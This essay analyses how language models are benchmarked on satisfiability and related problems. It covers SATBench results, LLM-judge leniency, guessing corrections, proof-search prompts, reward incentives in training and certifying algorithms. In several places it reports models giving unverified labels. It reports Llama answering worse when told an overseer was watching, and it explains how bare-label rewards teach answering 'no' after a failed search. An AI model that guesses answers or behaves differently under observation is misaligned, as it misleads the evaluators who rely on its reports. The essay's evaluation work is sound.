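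The lean toward "satisfiable" was common, but DeepSeek R1 did better on the unsatisfiable puzzles. Its balanced accuracy was within a point of o4-mini's, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model that leaned toward "satisfiable". Between the easy puzzles, with 4 to 19 conditions, and the hard ones, o4-mini lost 6 points on satisfiable items and 33 on unsatisfiable ones, while R1 lost 23 and 15. A system that answers "no" whenever its search finds no solution would have lost points only on satisfiable items. R1 partly fit that pattern. o4-mini's results look more like those of a system that answers "satisfiable" when it is stuck.

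The assumption that every error is a wrong label probably fails for DeepSeek-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs. It scored 31.2% overall, while a model that gave every puzzle one of the two labels without reading it would score about 50%. DeepSeek-Distill-7B probably often failed to finish with a label, which counts as an error on both kinds of puzzle. So its 42.1% on unsatisfiable items doesn't mean that it called the other 57.9% satisfiable.

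In the worst cases, a solver may have to rule out all 2^n assignments to show that a puzzle is unsatisfiable, and Wei and colleagues suggest that this is why unsatisfiable puzzles are harder. But many refutations need only part of the formula. An UNSAT core is a subset of a formula's clauses that is unsatisfiable on its own. If removing any one clause from a core would make it satisfiable, the core has more clauses than variables. In a puzzle with 20 conditions, such a core therefore involves at most 19 variables, even though the average SATBench formula has 36. The worked example in the paper has four clauses, and a single chain of forced values refutes it. On easy puzzles, o4-mini and R1 both labeled 98.2% of the unsatisfiable items correctly, a slightly higher share than for the satisfiable ones. The difficulty may come more from finding the few conflicting conditions among dozens of others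 than from checking every assignment.

### Right labels and valid reasoning

The models had to justify their labels, so Wei and colleagues also measured how often the five best models supported a correct label with valid reasoning. They used GPT-4o to judge the reasoning.

| Model | Satisfiable: right label | Satisfiable: valid assignment | Unsatisfiable: right label | Unsatisfiable: judged valid |
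|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 51.9% | 60.7% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0% | 46.1% | 66.4% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.1% | 63.3% | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| o4-mini | 95.0% | 73.2% | 83.6% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

Every model's score fell more on satisfiable puzzles than on unsatisfiable ones when a correct answer also needed a valid assignment or explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, fell from 83.0% to 46.1% on satisfiable puzzles and from 66.4% to 61.1% on unsatisfiable ones. This means that 44% of its correct "satisfiable" answers lacked a valid assignment, while 8% of its correct "unsatisfiable" answers lacked a valid explanation.

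Wei and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer "satisfiable" without checking an assignment. This would produce a gap like the one observed, because a model that answers "satisfiable" when stuck gains unearned points only on satisfiable puzzles. But the judge also applied quite different tests to the two kinds of puzzle, and the test for unsatisfiable puzzles was easier to pass.

For a satisfiable puzzle, GPT-4o had to extract a truth value for each variable from the model's reasoning, treating any variable the reasoning did not mention as false, and then evaluate every clause. One missing or misread value could make it reject a correct solution. For an unsatisfiable puzzle, the researchers told GPT-4o that the puzzle was unsatisfiable and why. It then had to decide whether the reasoning "correctly identifies or meaningfully reflects the cause of unsatisfiability", even if the reasoning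 did not name that cause. Reasoning that pointed to the right conditions could pass even if one of its steps was wrong.

The instructions asked for logical precision and may have been too strict in one respect. A formula can have several UNSAT cores, so a correct refutation might not match the reason that the judge saw. Human reviewers agreed with 93 of 100 judgments. The main mistake, which affected satisfiable problems, was that GPT-4o missed part of an assignment and rejected sound reasoning. If half of the 100 examples were satisfiable and all seven mistakes were of this kind, the judge wrongly rejected 14% of the satisfiable examples. Errors at that rate could not fully explain Claude's gap of 37 points.

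Part of the gap may also come from a difference in the work required, since an assignment has to satisfy every condition and a refutation may use only a few. To find out how much comes from the judge's leniency, a tester could take valid refutations, reverse one step in each, and count how many the judge still accepts. Assignments don't need a judge if models write them in a fixed format.

The correction for guessing provides a rough cross-check because it estimates k, the share of unsatisfiable puzzles that a model refuted, without using the judge's verdicts on refutations. o4-mini failed to give a valid assignment for 26.8% of satisfiable puzzles and answered "no" to 5.0%, so its guessing rate g is 0.050/0.268, or about 0.19. Its accuracy on unsatisfiable puzzles was 83.6%, which at that guessing rate gives a k of about 80%.

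| Model | Guessing rate g | Estimated share refuted, k | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.19 | 80% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.52 | 80% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.46 | 72% | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.32 | 51% | 61.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.48 | 24% | 52.4% |

The estimates agree within 3 points for the two DeepSeek models, but for o4-mini, k is 6 points higher than the judge's figure. GPT-4o may have rejected some sound refutations, or o4-mini may have guessed "no" more often on unsatisfiable puzzles than on satisfiable ones, for instance because something in the story revealed the label. Some of o4-mini's valid assignments could also have been wrongly rejected. If it had given valid assignments for 86% of satisfiable puzzles instead of 73%, g would be higher and k would drop to 74%.

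That last explanation fails for Claude and QwQ, since it would lower their k and widen the gap. If GPT-4o judged leniently, that would explain why it accepted so many more of their refutations than the estimate allows. Missing labels would also explain it, because the calculation counts every wrong answer on a satisfiable puzzle as a "no", including responses that gave no label. For k to match the judge's figure, QwQ would have to have answered "no" on about 8% of satisfiable puzzles and given no label on another 15%. For Claude, the figures are 7% and 10%. Counting the missing labels would show which explanation is right. The estimate is also weak because the paper reports the rate of valid assignments only as an average over all difficulty levels, and the guessing rate probably rises with difficulty.

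### Formulas with two literals per clause

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program instead of a judge to check assignments. It also uses formulas that ordinary software can solve easily. Each clause has two literals, so (x or y) means that if x is false then y is true, and if y is false then x is true. Such a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable x, one chain of these implications leads from "x" to "not x" and another leads back. Together, the two chains form a short refutation that is easy to follow.

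The researchers built unsatisfiable formulas around a pair of such chains and used three other methods to build satisfiable ones. At each size, they generated ten formulas per method and worded each formula in six ways, such as rules about team membership, party guests or lit rooms. They gave the resulting 60 prompts per method and size to seven open models with roughly 15 to 120 billion parameters.

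Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, correctly labeled between 93% and 100% of the prompts from one of the satisfiable recipes, depending on formula size. In this recipe, most variables must equal or oppose some other variable. The model gave a valid assignment for only one prompt in 60 at the smallest size and for none at the larger sizes. It also answered "satisfiable" on 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas, so a program that always printed "satisfiable" would have had nearly the same record.

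The other six models were reasoning models, and they answered "satisfiable" to between 10.5% and 34.0% of the unsatisfiable formulas. Most of them got much worse as the formulas grew. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, was right on more than 90% of unsatisfiable formulas with up to 20 clauses but only 40.0% of those with 100 clauses. Its outputs never hit the length limit, and all of its errors on unsatisfiable formulas were "satisfiable" answers. It moved toward giving that answer every time as the formulas grew, and at 100 clauses it called 60% of the unsatisfiable formulas and all of the satisfiable ones satisfiable. Qwen3-Next-80B was the most accurate on unsatisfiable formulas with 100 clauses, at 76.7%.

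Valid assignments declined even faster than correct labels. On the recipe where Llama did well, GPT-OSS labeled every formula correctly at every size, but its rate of valid assignments fell from 83.3% at 10 clauses to 8.3% at 50.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model with about 15 billion parameters, failed in a different way. It scored 0% on unsatisfiable formulas with 50 or more clauses. Across all sizes, its accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas averaged 32%, and it called only 20.2% of them satisfiable, so nearly half of its responses contained no usable answer. Its limit was 16,384 tokens, half that of most of the other models, and many of its outputs were cut off. Es-sebbani and colleagues reasonably counted these as errors, but a reader who sees only the 0% could easily mistake a model that ran out of tokens for one that was confidently wrong. A benchmark should report the number of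 missing answers alongside the number of wrong ones.

Each recipe produces only one label, so a model that recognizes the recipe can answer correctly without solving the formula, and balanced accuracy can't be computed within a recipe. Each setting also has only ten formulas, and the six wordings of a formula are not independent tests. A difference of several points between two cells may therefore be chance, though a fall from above 90% to 40% is unlikely to be.

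The study also suggests that some errors on SATBench may come from misreading the story rather than failing to solve the formula. Performance dropped by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph of a detective, spy or heist story, compared with the fixed sentence patterns. SATBench conditions should be easier to read than those paragraphs because they are usually single sentences.

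### Which answer is the easy one

Hazra and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 both the decision and the search version of their restaurant puzzles. In the decision version, which asks only for "yes" or "no", every model except R1 had trouble recognizing unsatisfiable formulas. In the search version, the accuracy of those four models fell to about 10% near the clause density where half the formulas are satisfiable, and worked examples in the prompt didn't help. R1 did better near that density than the other models did on the easy formulas.

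In the decision version, "yes" and "no" take equal effort, but in the search version, "yes" requires an assignment and "no" only an empty answer. The same model may therefore tend to say "satisfiable" on one benchmark and "unsatisfiable" on another. Testers need to measure this tendency again for each answer format.

The length of R1's reasoning is modest evidence that it did more than count clauses. At high densities, where the clause count alone is enough to predict the answer, R1 still wrote a lot because it tried several approaches before concluding that none would work. The other models wrote about the same amount whatever the size of the problem. But R1's reasoning was sometimes faulty. It skipped a clause, or relied on a value it had already withdrawn, and on one unsatisfiable puzzle it gave an order that it said would please everyone.

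Zhang and colleagues included GPT-5, released in August 2025, in their tests. On formulas with two literals per clause, GPT-5 and a few other reasoning models could reliably tell satisfiable formulas from nearly identical unsatisfiable ones, even with more than 50 variables. With three literals per clause, the researchers found that the models were very limited beyond about 25 variables. GPT-5 did well on small formulas but did worse as the formulas grew.

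### A prompt that raised accuracy from 13% to 85%

A prompt might remove a model's errors on unsatisfiable formulas if they come from a habit of saying "satisfiable". Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, tried this with Llama3-70B, another Meta model from 2024, using formulas of medium difficulty for it so that it would solve some and fail on others. They accepted a "satisfiable" answer only with a valid assignment, but accepted an "unsatisfiable" answer on the label alone. Despite this easier rule for unsatisfiable formulas, Llama was right on only 15.9% of them, compared with 52.6% of the satisfiable ones. It answered "satisfiable" in 80% of its completed answers to unsatisfiable formulas.

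The researchers then gave the model a set of unsatisfiable formulas again, with two different prompts. In one, they told it that its previous answer might be incorrect and asked it to try again carefully. In the other, they told it that its previous answer had claimed SAT but "This formula may be UNSAT", and asked it to try to prove unsatisfiability by choosing a variable, considering both values, following the forced consequences and looking for a clause that cannot be true. They also told it to claim "satisfiable" only if it gave a complete assignment and checked every clause.

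| Condition | Accuracy | Wrong "satisfiable" answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 13.3% | |
| Retry | 10.0% | 6 of 52 |
| Proof-search prompt | 85.0% | 44 of 52 |

Sourav and Balwani attribute the gain to the method that the prompt describes. They may be right, since a model that splits into cases and follows the consequences correctly to the end will refute any unsatisfiable formula. But every formula in the experiment was unsatisfiable, so a model that ignored the formulas and answered "unsatisfiable" 85% of the time would also score 85%. The prompt also gave Llama a strong hint to guess "unsatisfiable", because it stated that Llama had answered "satisfiable" and suggested that the truth might be the opposite.

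Their evidence that Llama changed more than its answer label comes from its written reasoning. They used text patterns to assign each sentence a role. Sentences that searched for a contradiction rose from 6.6% to 11.0% of the total, and sentences that moved toward a "satisfiable" conclusion fell from 2.6% to 1.1%. This shows that Llama wrote more of what the prompt asked for, but not that the contradictions were real. The patterns match wording rather than logic, so a sentence that falsely announces a contradiction gets the same role as one that derives it.

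Another result in the paper weakens the case further. Before the intervention, the researchers tried to use the same kinds of features to separate wrong "satisfiable" reasoning from correct "unsatisfiable" reasoning. They used a score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Using the whole text but leaving out features tied to the answer, they reached about 0.8 for the two Llama models and 0.9 for OLMo2-13B, a smaller open model. Using only the sentences before the answer, they reached between 0.51 and 0.57, so the organization of the reasoning was of little help until the model was already committing to an answer.

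The retry result suggests that some of Llama's answers were unstable. The percentages fit a set of 60 formulas, of which Llama originally got 8 right and called 52 satisfiable. The 10.0% reported after the retry would then be 6 formulas, which matches the 6 corrections the table lists among the 52. If that accounting is right, all 8 originally correct answers became wrong when Llama was told that its previous answer might be incorrect. The accounting is uncertain because the paper also describes rerunning only the 52 failures, and 8 formulas are very few. But Llama also called even more of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable when the researchers told it that an overseer was watching, or that it should appear attentive.

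The missing control is to run the proof-search prompt on satisfiable formulas of the same size that Llama had also called satisfiable. The prompt would need no changes, since its statement about the previous answer would still be true. Without this control, the published 85.0% could mean that Llama refuted most of the unsatisfiable formulas or none of them. If Llama answered "unsatisfiable" to 20% of the control formulas for which it gave no valid assignment, the correction for guessing would put the share of unsatisfiable formulas it had refuted at 81%. If it answered "unsatisfiable" to 80% of those control formulas, the share would be 25%, and at 85% it would be zero.

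The prompt may also have made Llama better at checking its work without leading it to a proof. A model that has to check every clause may notice that its proposed assignment fails and answer "unsatisfiable" because it has no better answer. That answer would come from a failed search. On satisfiable formulas, such a model would keep its valid assignments and answer "unsatisfiable" to most of the rest, whereas a model that had only switched its guess would lose valid assignments too.

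A second control would separate the effect of hinting that a formula may be unsatisfiable from the effect of giving instructions for splitting into cases. One prompt could include only the hint and another only the instructions. Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that their retry prompt was much shorter and less detailed than the proof-search prompt, and that they used a solver's labels to choose which formulas to rerun. In practice, nobody would know in advance which "satisfiable" answers needed the proof-search prompt, so its effect on satisfiable formulas matters as much as its effect on unsatisfiable ones.

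The two Qwen3 models in the study, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, labeled nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas correctly even under the ordinary prompts. This result rules out a bias toward answering "satisfiable," but it doesn't show how many of the formulas the models had proved unsatisfiable, because the researchers graded only the labels.

### Later models and tools

None of these evaluations includes a model from late 2026, so they can't show whether the strongest current systems are still biased toward answering "satisfiable". New scores on the existing SATBench puzzles would also need careful reading, because some of those puzzles have been used for training. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trained language models on 1,575 of the 2,100 puzzles and kept 525 for testing. A builder who tests a newer model on SATBench should generate new puzzles by the same method.

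Sun and Meel's models could also write programs that call a solver, which changes what the label measures. Hazra and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, scored almost 100% in the best case when it only had to translate the restaurant puzzles for a solver. With a solver, a wrong answer usually means a wrong translation, so Sun and Meel reward a model for translating the puzzle faithfully. They use the solver z3 to check whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to the original, meaning that exactly the same assignments satisfy both.

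Checking whether a model's formula is equivalent to the correct one is a demanding test for satisfiable puzzles but useless for unsatisfiable ones. All unsatisfiable formulas are equivalent because no assignment satisfies any of them, so a model could ignore the story, submit "x and not x", and pass. To check the translation of an unsatisfiable puzzle, a program has to compare the two formulas clause by clause.

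## Choosing questions whose answers can be checked

The simplest way to keep unproved negative answers out of a benchmark is to use only problems that have a solution and give credit only for the solution itself. A bare "satisfiable" earns nothing, and "unsatisfiable" is always wrong. A builder who wants to keep negative answers can instead choose problems where either answer has a short certificate. Both choices have drawbacks, and the answer to a question that asks for a number or a list can still depend on an unproved "no".

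### Using only solvable problems

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, built a benchmark (NPPC) from 25 NP-complete problems, including satisfiability with three literals per clause, bin packing and the traveling salesman problem. Textbooks state these as yes-or-no questions, but NPPC asks for the solution itself because a model might guess a yes-or-no answer. For each problem, Yang and colleagues wrote one function that generates items of any size, always with at least one solution, and another that checks a proposed solution and reports any errors. A traveling salesman item comes with a target length, and the checker rejects any answer that is not a round trip or that exceeds the target. Checking an answer doesn't require knowing the shortest trip, so grading stays fast as the items grow.

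A generator can guarantee that a formula has a solution by picking a secret assignment first and then adding only random clauses that this assignment satisfies. This is fast at any size, but the clauses reveal information about the assignment. There are eight ways to place "not" in a clause with three given variables, and the secret assignment makes exactly one of them false. Among the other seven, each variable's literal is true in four and false in three, so each variable tends to appear more often in the form that the secret assignment makes true. At a density of 4.27 clauses per variable, a system that sets every variable to match its more common form will agree with the secret assignment on about 70% of the variables. This rarely solves the formula, but it gives the system a better starting point than a random guess. A builder can avoid this by generating ordinary random formulas and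 keeping those that a solver can satisfy, which limits the size to what the solver can handle.

For *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) read about 3,500 mathematics competition problems and kept 126 in which the contestant has to construct something, such as a matrix or a coloring. Each problem comes with a checker and usually with several versions, which help expose lucky and memorized answers. One item asks for a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3 with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else, and its other versions change the size. (The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others.) OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the 14 models tested, had an average accuracy of 53.8% but solved every version of only 34.9% of the problems.

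In both benchmarks, the checker needs only the problem and the proposed solution. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether a solution is the best possible, so its grader needs the optimal score too. The benchmark sets ten kinds of task on 10,000 small graphs sampled from real networks, such as flight routes and scientific collaborations. The grader extracts the proposed path or set of nodes from the model's response, checks that it obeys the rules, and compares its score with the optimum, which the researchers found by exhaustive search. A response counts as correct, suboptimal, hallucinatory (it breaks the rules) or missing.

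In one example, the models had to find the largest clique among five researchers, Claudiu, Daniel, Nicola, Fabien and Valentin. A clique is a group in which everyone has worked with everyone else. DeepSeek-V2 named everyone but Fabien, which is correct. GPT-4o named Daniel, Nicola and Valentin, who form a clique, but a smaller one. Llama3-8B named Claudiu, Daniel, Nicola and Fabien, although Claudiu and Fabien have never worked together. A grader that checked only the size of the group would have accepted this answer, because the largest clique also has four members.

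Checking only that an answer follows the rules, not that it is optimal, would also be too generous. Any two coauthors form a clique, so a model could always give a valid answer by copying one line of the problem. On the larger graphs of the six NP-complete tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave valid answers 51.9% of the time and optimal ones 7.2% of the time. Exhaustive search could find the optimum because these graphs are small. Those for the clique task have at most 30 nodes, and so at most about a billion subsets. NPPC avoids this size limit by stating a target, but a model gets no credit for beating it.

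None of the three benchmarks tests whether a system can recognize an impossible problem, and a system can use the fact that every item has a solution. Yang and colleagues quote DeepSeek R1's reasoning on an item that asks for a short string containing a given set of shorter ones. R1 expressed uncertainty, noted that the problem statement says a solution exists, and then guessed a string, writing that some of the required pieces might be missing. The guess did not harm the benchmark, because a checker rejects a string with missing pieces. If the set had also contained impossible items and the problem statement had not promised a solution, R1 could have written "no solution" at the same point and often been right.

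A benchmark made only of solvable problems can still measure how often a model wrongly claims that no solution exists. Such claims made up 10% of the reasoning model QwQ's errors on MathConstruct. Builders can count them with certainty because every problem has a solution. But a model that never answers "no solution" avoids this mistake, and its score doesn't show how it would handle an unsolvable problem. This gap matters more in training. Yang and colleagues point to several groups that train models on NP-complete problems. If every training problem has a solution, the answer "no solution" is never rewarded, and training can only make it rarer.

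### Leaving out questions that are easy to guess

People who assemble problems for reinforcement learning have a stronger reason than benchmark builders to avoid yes-or-no questions, because a lucky guess in training changes the model instead of just raising its score. In this kind of training, a model writes several responses to a problem, a program scores the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Each response includes the reasoning that led to the answer, so a lucky guess can reinforce faulty reasoning.

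*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a typical training rule. Apart from a term that keeps the model close to its previous version, the rule strengthens each response in proportion to its reward minus the average reward of the responses to the same problem. Suppose a model writes eight responses to an unsolvable problem. Two correctly prove that no solution exists, four try a few possibilities, give up and answer "no", and two wrongly answer "yes". If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.75, so each of the six "no" responses is strengthened by 0.25 and each "yes" is weakened by 0.75. The four responses that gave up receive twice as much reinforcement in total as the two that proved there was no solution.

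Solvable problems in the same training set weaken this incentive, because giving up on them earns nothing, but they don't remove it. Suppose half the problems are unsolvable and the model finds a witness for 80% of the solvable ones. As calculated earlier, a "no" after a failed search is then right 83% of the time. If "yes" requires a witness, no other answer would earn the model more after a failed search. So rewarding the final yes or no teaches a model to answer "no" whenever its search fails, even when the two labels are equally common.

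The Kimi Team reports that some complex problems have answers that are easy to guess, so a model can be right for the wrong reasons. It therefore excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. For the remaining problems, it had a model guess the answer without writing any reasoning, and dropped the problem if any of eight guesses was right. If a model guessed "yes" and "no" equally often, it would answer a yes-or-no question correctly at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time, so this test would catch nearly all such questions. But a model that guesses "yes" 90% of the time would miss a correct answer of "no" on all eight tries 43% of the time. Excluding all yes-or-no questions is therefore safer than relying on the guessing test.

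In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) filtered an initial collection of 643,374 mathematics problems for the same purpose, using text patterns and a language model to find questions with a limited choice of answers. The filters matched 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 5,375 yes-or-no questions and 949 true/false questions. The last two groups are only about 1% of the collection, but the loss is uneven because 4,615 of the yes-or-no questions came from a set of olympiad problems.

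Their method of screening answer keys also works less well for yes-or-no questions. When they had to extract answers from written solutions, they kept a problem only if a language model reached the listed answer at least once. A small Llama model had 64 attempts at each problem, and a large one had 5 to 8 attempts at many of them. A match is reasonable evidence that an answer such as 841 is correct, because a model is unlikely to reach it by chance. But when the only possible answers are yes and no, a wrong key would usually pass too.

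Both teams also left out proofs, because a program can't easily check a proof written in ordinary language. In *Big-Math*, the proof filter matched 40,509 problems. Excluding both decision questions and proofs removes almost all impossibility problems, since "is there a whole number such that...?" is a decision question and "prove that no whole number..." asks for a proof.

Albalak and colleagues recovered 47,010 of the multiple-choice questions by having a language model rewrite them without the options. Rewriting a yes-or-no question is harder. Asking for a solution reveals that one exists. Asking how many solutions there are avoids this, and a positive count is much harder to guess than "yes". But a system that has searched and found nothing will answer "zero", with no more evidence than it would have had for "no".

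### Problems with a certificate for both answers

A benchmark builder can keep negative answers and still check them by choosing problems in which impossibility has a short proof. Software engineers have studied such problems because they want to detect bugs. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, define a certifying algorithm as one that returns a certificate with every output. They argue that complex tasks call for such algorithms, and they know of more than a hundred. They begin with the example of a program that reports only whether a graph has a certain property, and say that this single bit gives the user no additional information about the graph.

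The property is whether the nodes can be colored with two colors so that every link joins nodes of different colors. The same problem comes up in timetables. Suppose five committees, A to E, each have to meet in one of two time slots, and committees that share a member can't meet at the same time. A shares a member with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. If A takes the first slot, B has to take the second, C the first, D the second and E the first. But E and A share a member, so they can't both meet in the first slot. The loop from A through B, C, D and E back to A has five links, and no loop with an odd number of links can alternate between two slots. The loop proves that no timetable works, even if there are a thousand other committees to schedule.

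A standard algorithm finds either the coloring or the loop. It colors one node red, gives its neighbors the other color, and continues outward, recording which neighbor determined each node's color. Then it checks every link. If a link joins two nodes of the same color, the algorithm follows the records from both nodes back to the start. The two paths are both of even length or both of odd length, so together with the link they contain an odd number of links. If the paths share a stretch near the start, it is removed from both, which leaves a loop with an odd number of links. If the graph has several separate parts, the algorithm does this in each.

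The checker for a "no" confirms that each link in the loop exists, that the loop closes and that the number of links is odd. McConnell and colleagues stress that the user only has to understand why an odd loop rules out a coloring. The check works whether or not every graph without a coloring contains such a loop. But this matters to a benchmark builder, because if some of those graphs had no odd loop, a system that correctly answered "no" on them would have nothing to submit.

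Linear inequalities also have certificates for both answers, as the Farkas multipliers in the first section showed. Take the system

x + 2y ≤ 4, 3x + y ≤ 7, x + y ≥ 4.

Twice the first inequality plus the second gives 5x + 5y ≤ 15, and five times the third gives 5x + 5y ≥ 20. These contradict each other, so the multipliers 2, 1 and 5 are a refutation. If the last inequality were x + y ≥ 3, the system would have the solution x = 2, y = 1. In general, the inequalities can be written as Ax ≤ b, where A is a table of coefficients and x and b are lists of numbers. The system has no solution exactly when there is a list of nonnegative multipliers c for which cᵀA is zero and cᵀb is negative. Multiplying the inequalities by these numbers and adding them would give 0 ≤ cᵀb, which is false. A grader should do this sum with exact fractions, because rounding could turn a tiny positive number into a negative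 one.

For equations, the multipliers may have either sign. Kurt Mehlhorn describes this case in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving several equations at once, produces either a solution or the multipliers. For example, the equations x + y = 4, y + z = 5 and x − z = 1 have no solution, because subtracting the second and third from the first leaves 0 = −2.

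Formulas with two literals per clause, on which several language models did poorly in the tests described earlier, fit the same pattern. Consider

(not x or y), (not x or not y), (x or z), (x or not z).

If x is true, the first clause makes y true, and the second then makes x false. If x is false, the third clause makes z true, and the fourth then makes x true. A system can submit this refutation as the list of literals x, y, not x, z, x. For each literal p and the next literal q, the checker looks for the clause (not p or q) in the formula. It also confirms that the list starts with a variable, passes through its negation and returns to the variable. With n variables there are 2n literals, and neither half of the list needs to repeat one, so the refutation has fewer than 4n steps, or fewer than 400 for a formula with 100 variables.

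With problems like these, a grader can require a certificate for either answer and give no credit for a bare "yes" or "no". Always giving the same answer, guessing from the number of clauses, and answering "no" after a failed search would then all score zero. The grader also wouldn't need an answer key, because a valid certificate proves the answer is correct.

The drawback is that ordinary algorithms solve all three kinds of problem in polynomial time. Yang and colleagues left such problems out of NPPC because a model that can run code could write the known algorithm. For a model without tools, the problems test whether it can carry out a long procedure accurately. Tang and colleagues found that this was hard for models from 2024. On four graph tasks that have fast algorithms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 82.2% of the small graphs and 58.7% of the large ones. But a high score on two-slot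 timetables is weak evidence that a model can solve harder ones. With three slots the problem becomes NP-complete, and no known kind of short certificate covers every impossible timetable.

Some problems between these extremes have short certificates for both answers but no known fast algorithm. Factoring has long been the standard example. The number 8,051 has a divisor between 2 and 90, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. It has no divisor between 2 and 80, and the same factorization proves this because 83 and 97 are prime. The checker multiplies the factors and confirms that each is prime, for which fast methods exist. A builder can make such items harder by using larger primes. They would test only one narrow skill, though, and items above a certain size wouldn't distinguish between systems because every system would fail them.

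### Numbers and lists that contain a "no"

A question with thousands of possible answers can still depend on a negative claim that nobody checks. "The largest clique has four members" means that a clique of four exists and that no larger one does. Naming the four members proves only the first part, just as Helsgaun's trip through Sweden doesn't by itself prove that no shorter trip exists. If a system answers "4" because it found a clique of four and failed to find a larger one, its answer still rests on a failed search.

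For some maxima, a short certificate can also prove that no larger value exists. McConnell and colleagues give the greatest common divisor as an example. The number 6 divides both 48 and 18, so their greatest common divisor is at least 6. Since 6 = 3 × 18 − 48, any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides 6, so it can't be larger than 6. A grader who asks for the divisor and the multipliers 3 and −1 can confirm the whole answer.

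Where no such certificate is available, builders usually supply the second half themselves. In MathConstruct, 31 of the 126 problems originally asked for a maximum or minimum. Balunović and colleagues state the value and ask for an object that attains it. The matrix item is one of these, as the competition asked for the smallest possible rank. Putting (i − j)² in row i and column j solves it, because i² − 2ij + j² is a sum of three terms that each contribute a rank of at most 1. The benchmark tests only this construction, but the competition also required a proof that rank 2 is impossible. In that short proof, the first three rows and columns form a block with zeros on the diagonal and, reading row by row, positive numbers a, b, c, d, e and f elsewhere. The determinant of this block is ade + bcf, which is positive, but every such determinant is zero in a matrix of rank 2.

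A grader still learns more from that than from the number alone. Balunović and colleagues compare the versions of a 2022 olympiad problem in two benchmarks, their own MathConstruct and Omni-MATH. An n-by-n board is filled with the numbers from 1 to n², and the problem is to find the smallest possible number of "uphill paths", along which the numbers increase. Omni-MATH accepts the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1, but MathConstruct requires a board with exactly that many paths, which is 25 when n is 4. Balunović and colleagues consider this much harder.

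Questions that ask for all possible values are the easiest to mistake for fully checkable ones. Problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Chen (2025) solves in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, is about covering a triangle of points with lines. For a whole number n ≥ 3, the points are the pairs (a, b) of positive whole numbers with a + b ≤ n + 1. A line is "sunny" if it is not horizontal, vertical or parallel to x + y = 0. Contestants must find every k for which n different lines can cover all the points with exactly k of them sunny. The answer is 0, 1 and 3 for every n.

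For n = 3 there are six points, and each value has a witness that takes a minute to check.

| Sunny lines | Three lines that cover the six points |
|---|---|
| 0 | x = 1, x = 2, x = 3 |
| 1 | x = 1, x = 2, y = x − 2 |
| 3 | y = x, 2x + y = 5, x + 2y = 5 |

Moving from n to n + 1 adds one diagonal row of points, which a single line that is not sunny can cover. So the same three values are possible for every larger n. The answer also implies that 2 and every value from 4 to n are impossible. For n = 10, three values have witnesses and the other eight do not.

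A program can try every arrangement for n = 3, 4 and 5, and will find the same list each time. A system that runs such a program, or works out the smallest case by hand, can answer "0, 1 and 3" without knowing why the list stops there. Balunović and colleagues found that this strategy helped models on their own MathConstruct problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8.1% of the items when told to write a brute-force search, and 16.7% when encouraged to search small cases and generalize. They kept these problems because they regard finding the pattern as real reasoning. They are right, and the model still has to build the object in MathConstruct. On the olympiad problem, a grader who sees only the list can't tell whether the system proved the answer or generalized from small cases.

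Chen has a short proof that the list is complete. A line is called long if it runs along one of the three edges of the triangle, and long lines are never sunny. The edges contain 3(n − 1) points, and a line that isn't long passes through at most two of them. If none of the n lines were long, they would cover at most 2n edge points, which is fewer than 3(n − 1) when n is 4 or more. So at least one line is long. Removing it and the points on its edge leaves a smaller triangle covered by n − 1 lines, with the same number of sunny ones. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3.

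In that case, if one line is long, the other two lines have to cover the three remaining points. One of them passes through two of these points and is not sunny, so the total is 0 or 1. If no line is long, each of the three lines passes through exactly two of the six points. A line joining two corners, or a corner to the middle of an adjacent edge, would be long, so each line joins a corner to the middle of the opposite edge. All three are then sunny, so the total is 3. A total of 2 is therefore impossible.

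A benchmark can recover part of this by asking, for n = 10, which values are possible and requiring ten lines for each value listed. A system that lists 2 will be unable to supply the lines, and one that leaves out 3 will disagree with the answer key. Only the reasons for excluding the other values remain unchecked, and checking those requires a proof that a program can read. Myers and Zhu supply one for this problem in Compfiles, a catalog of competition problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version leaves a blank for the set of possible values, and a grader still has to check what a system puts there, because "the set of all k for which such lines exist" would make the theorem true without answering the question.

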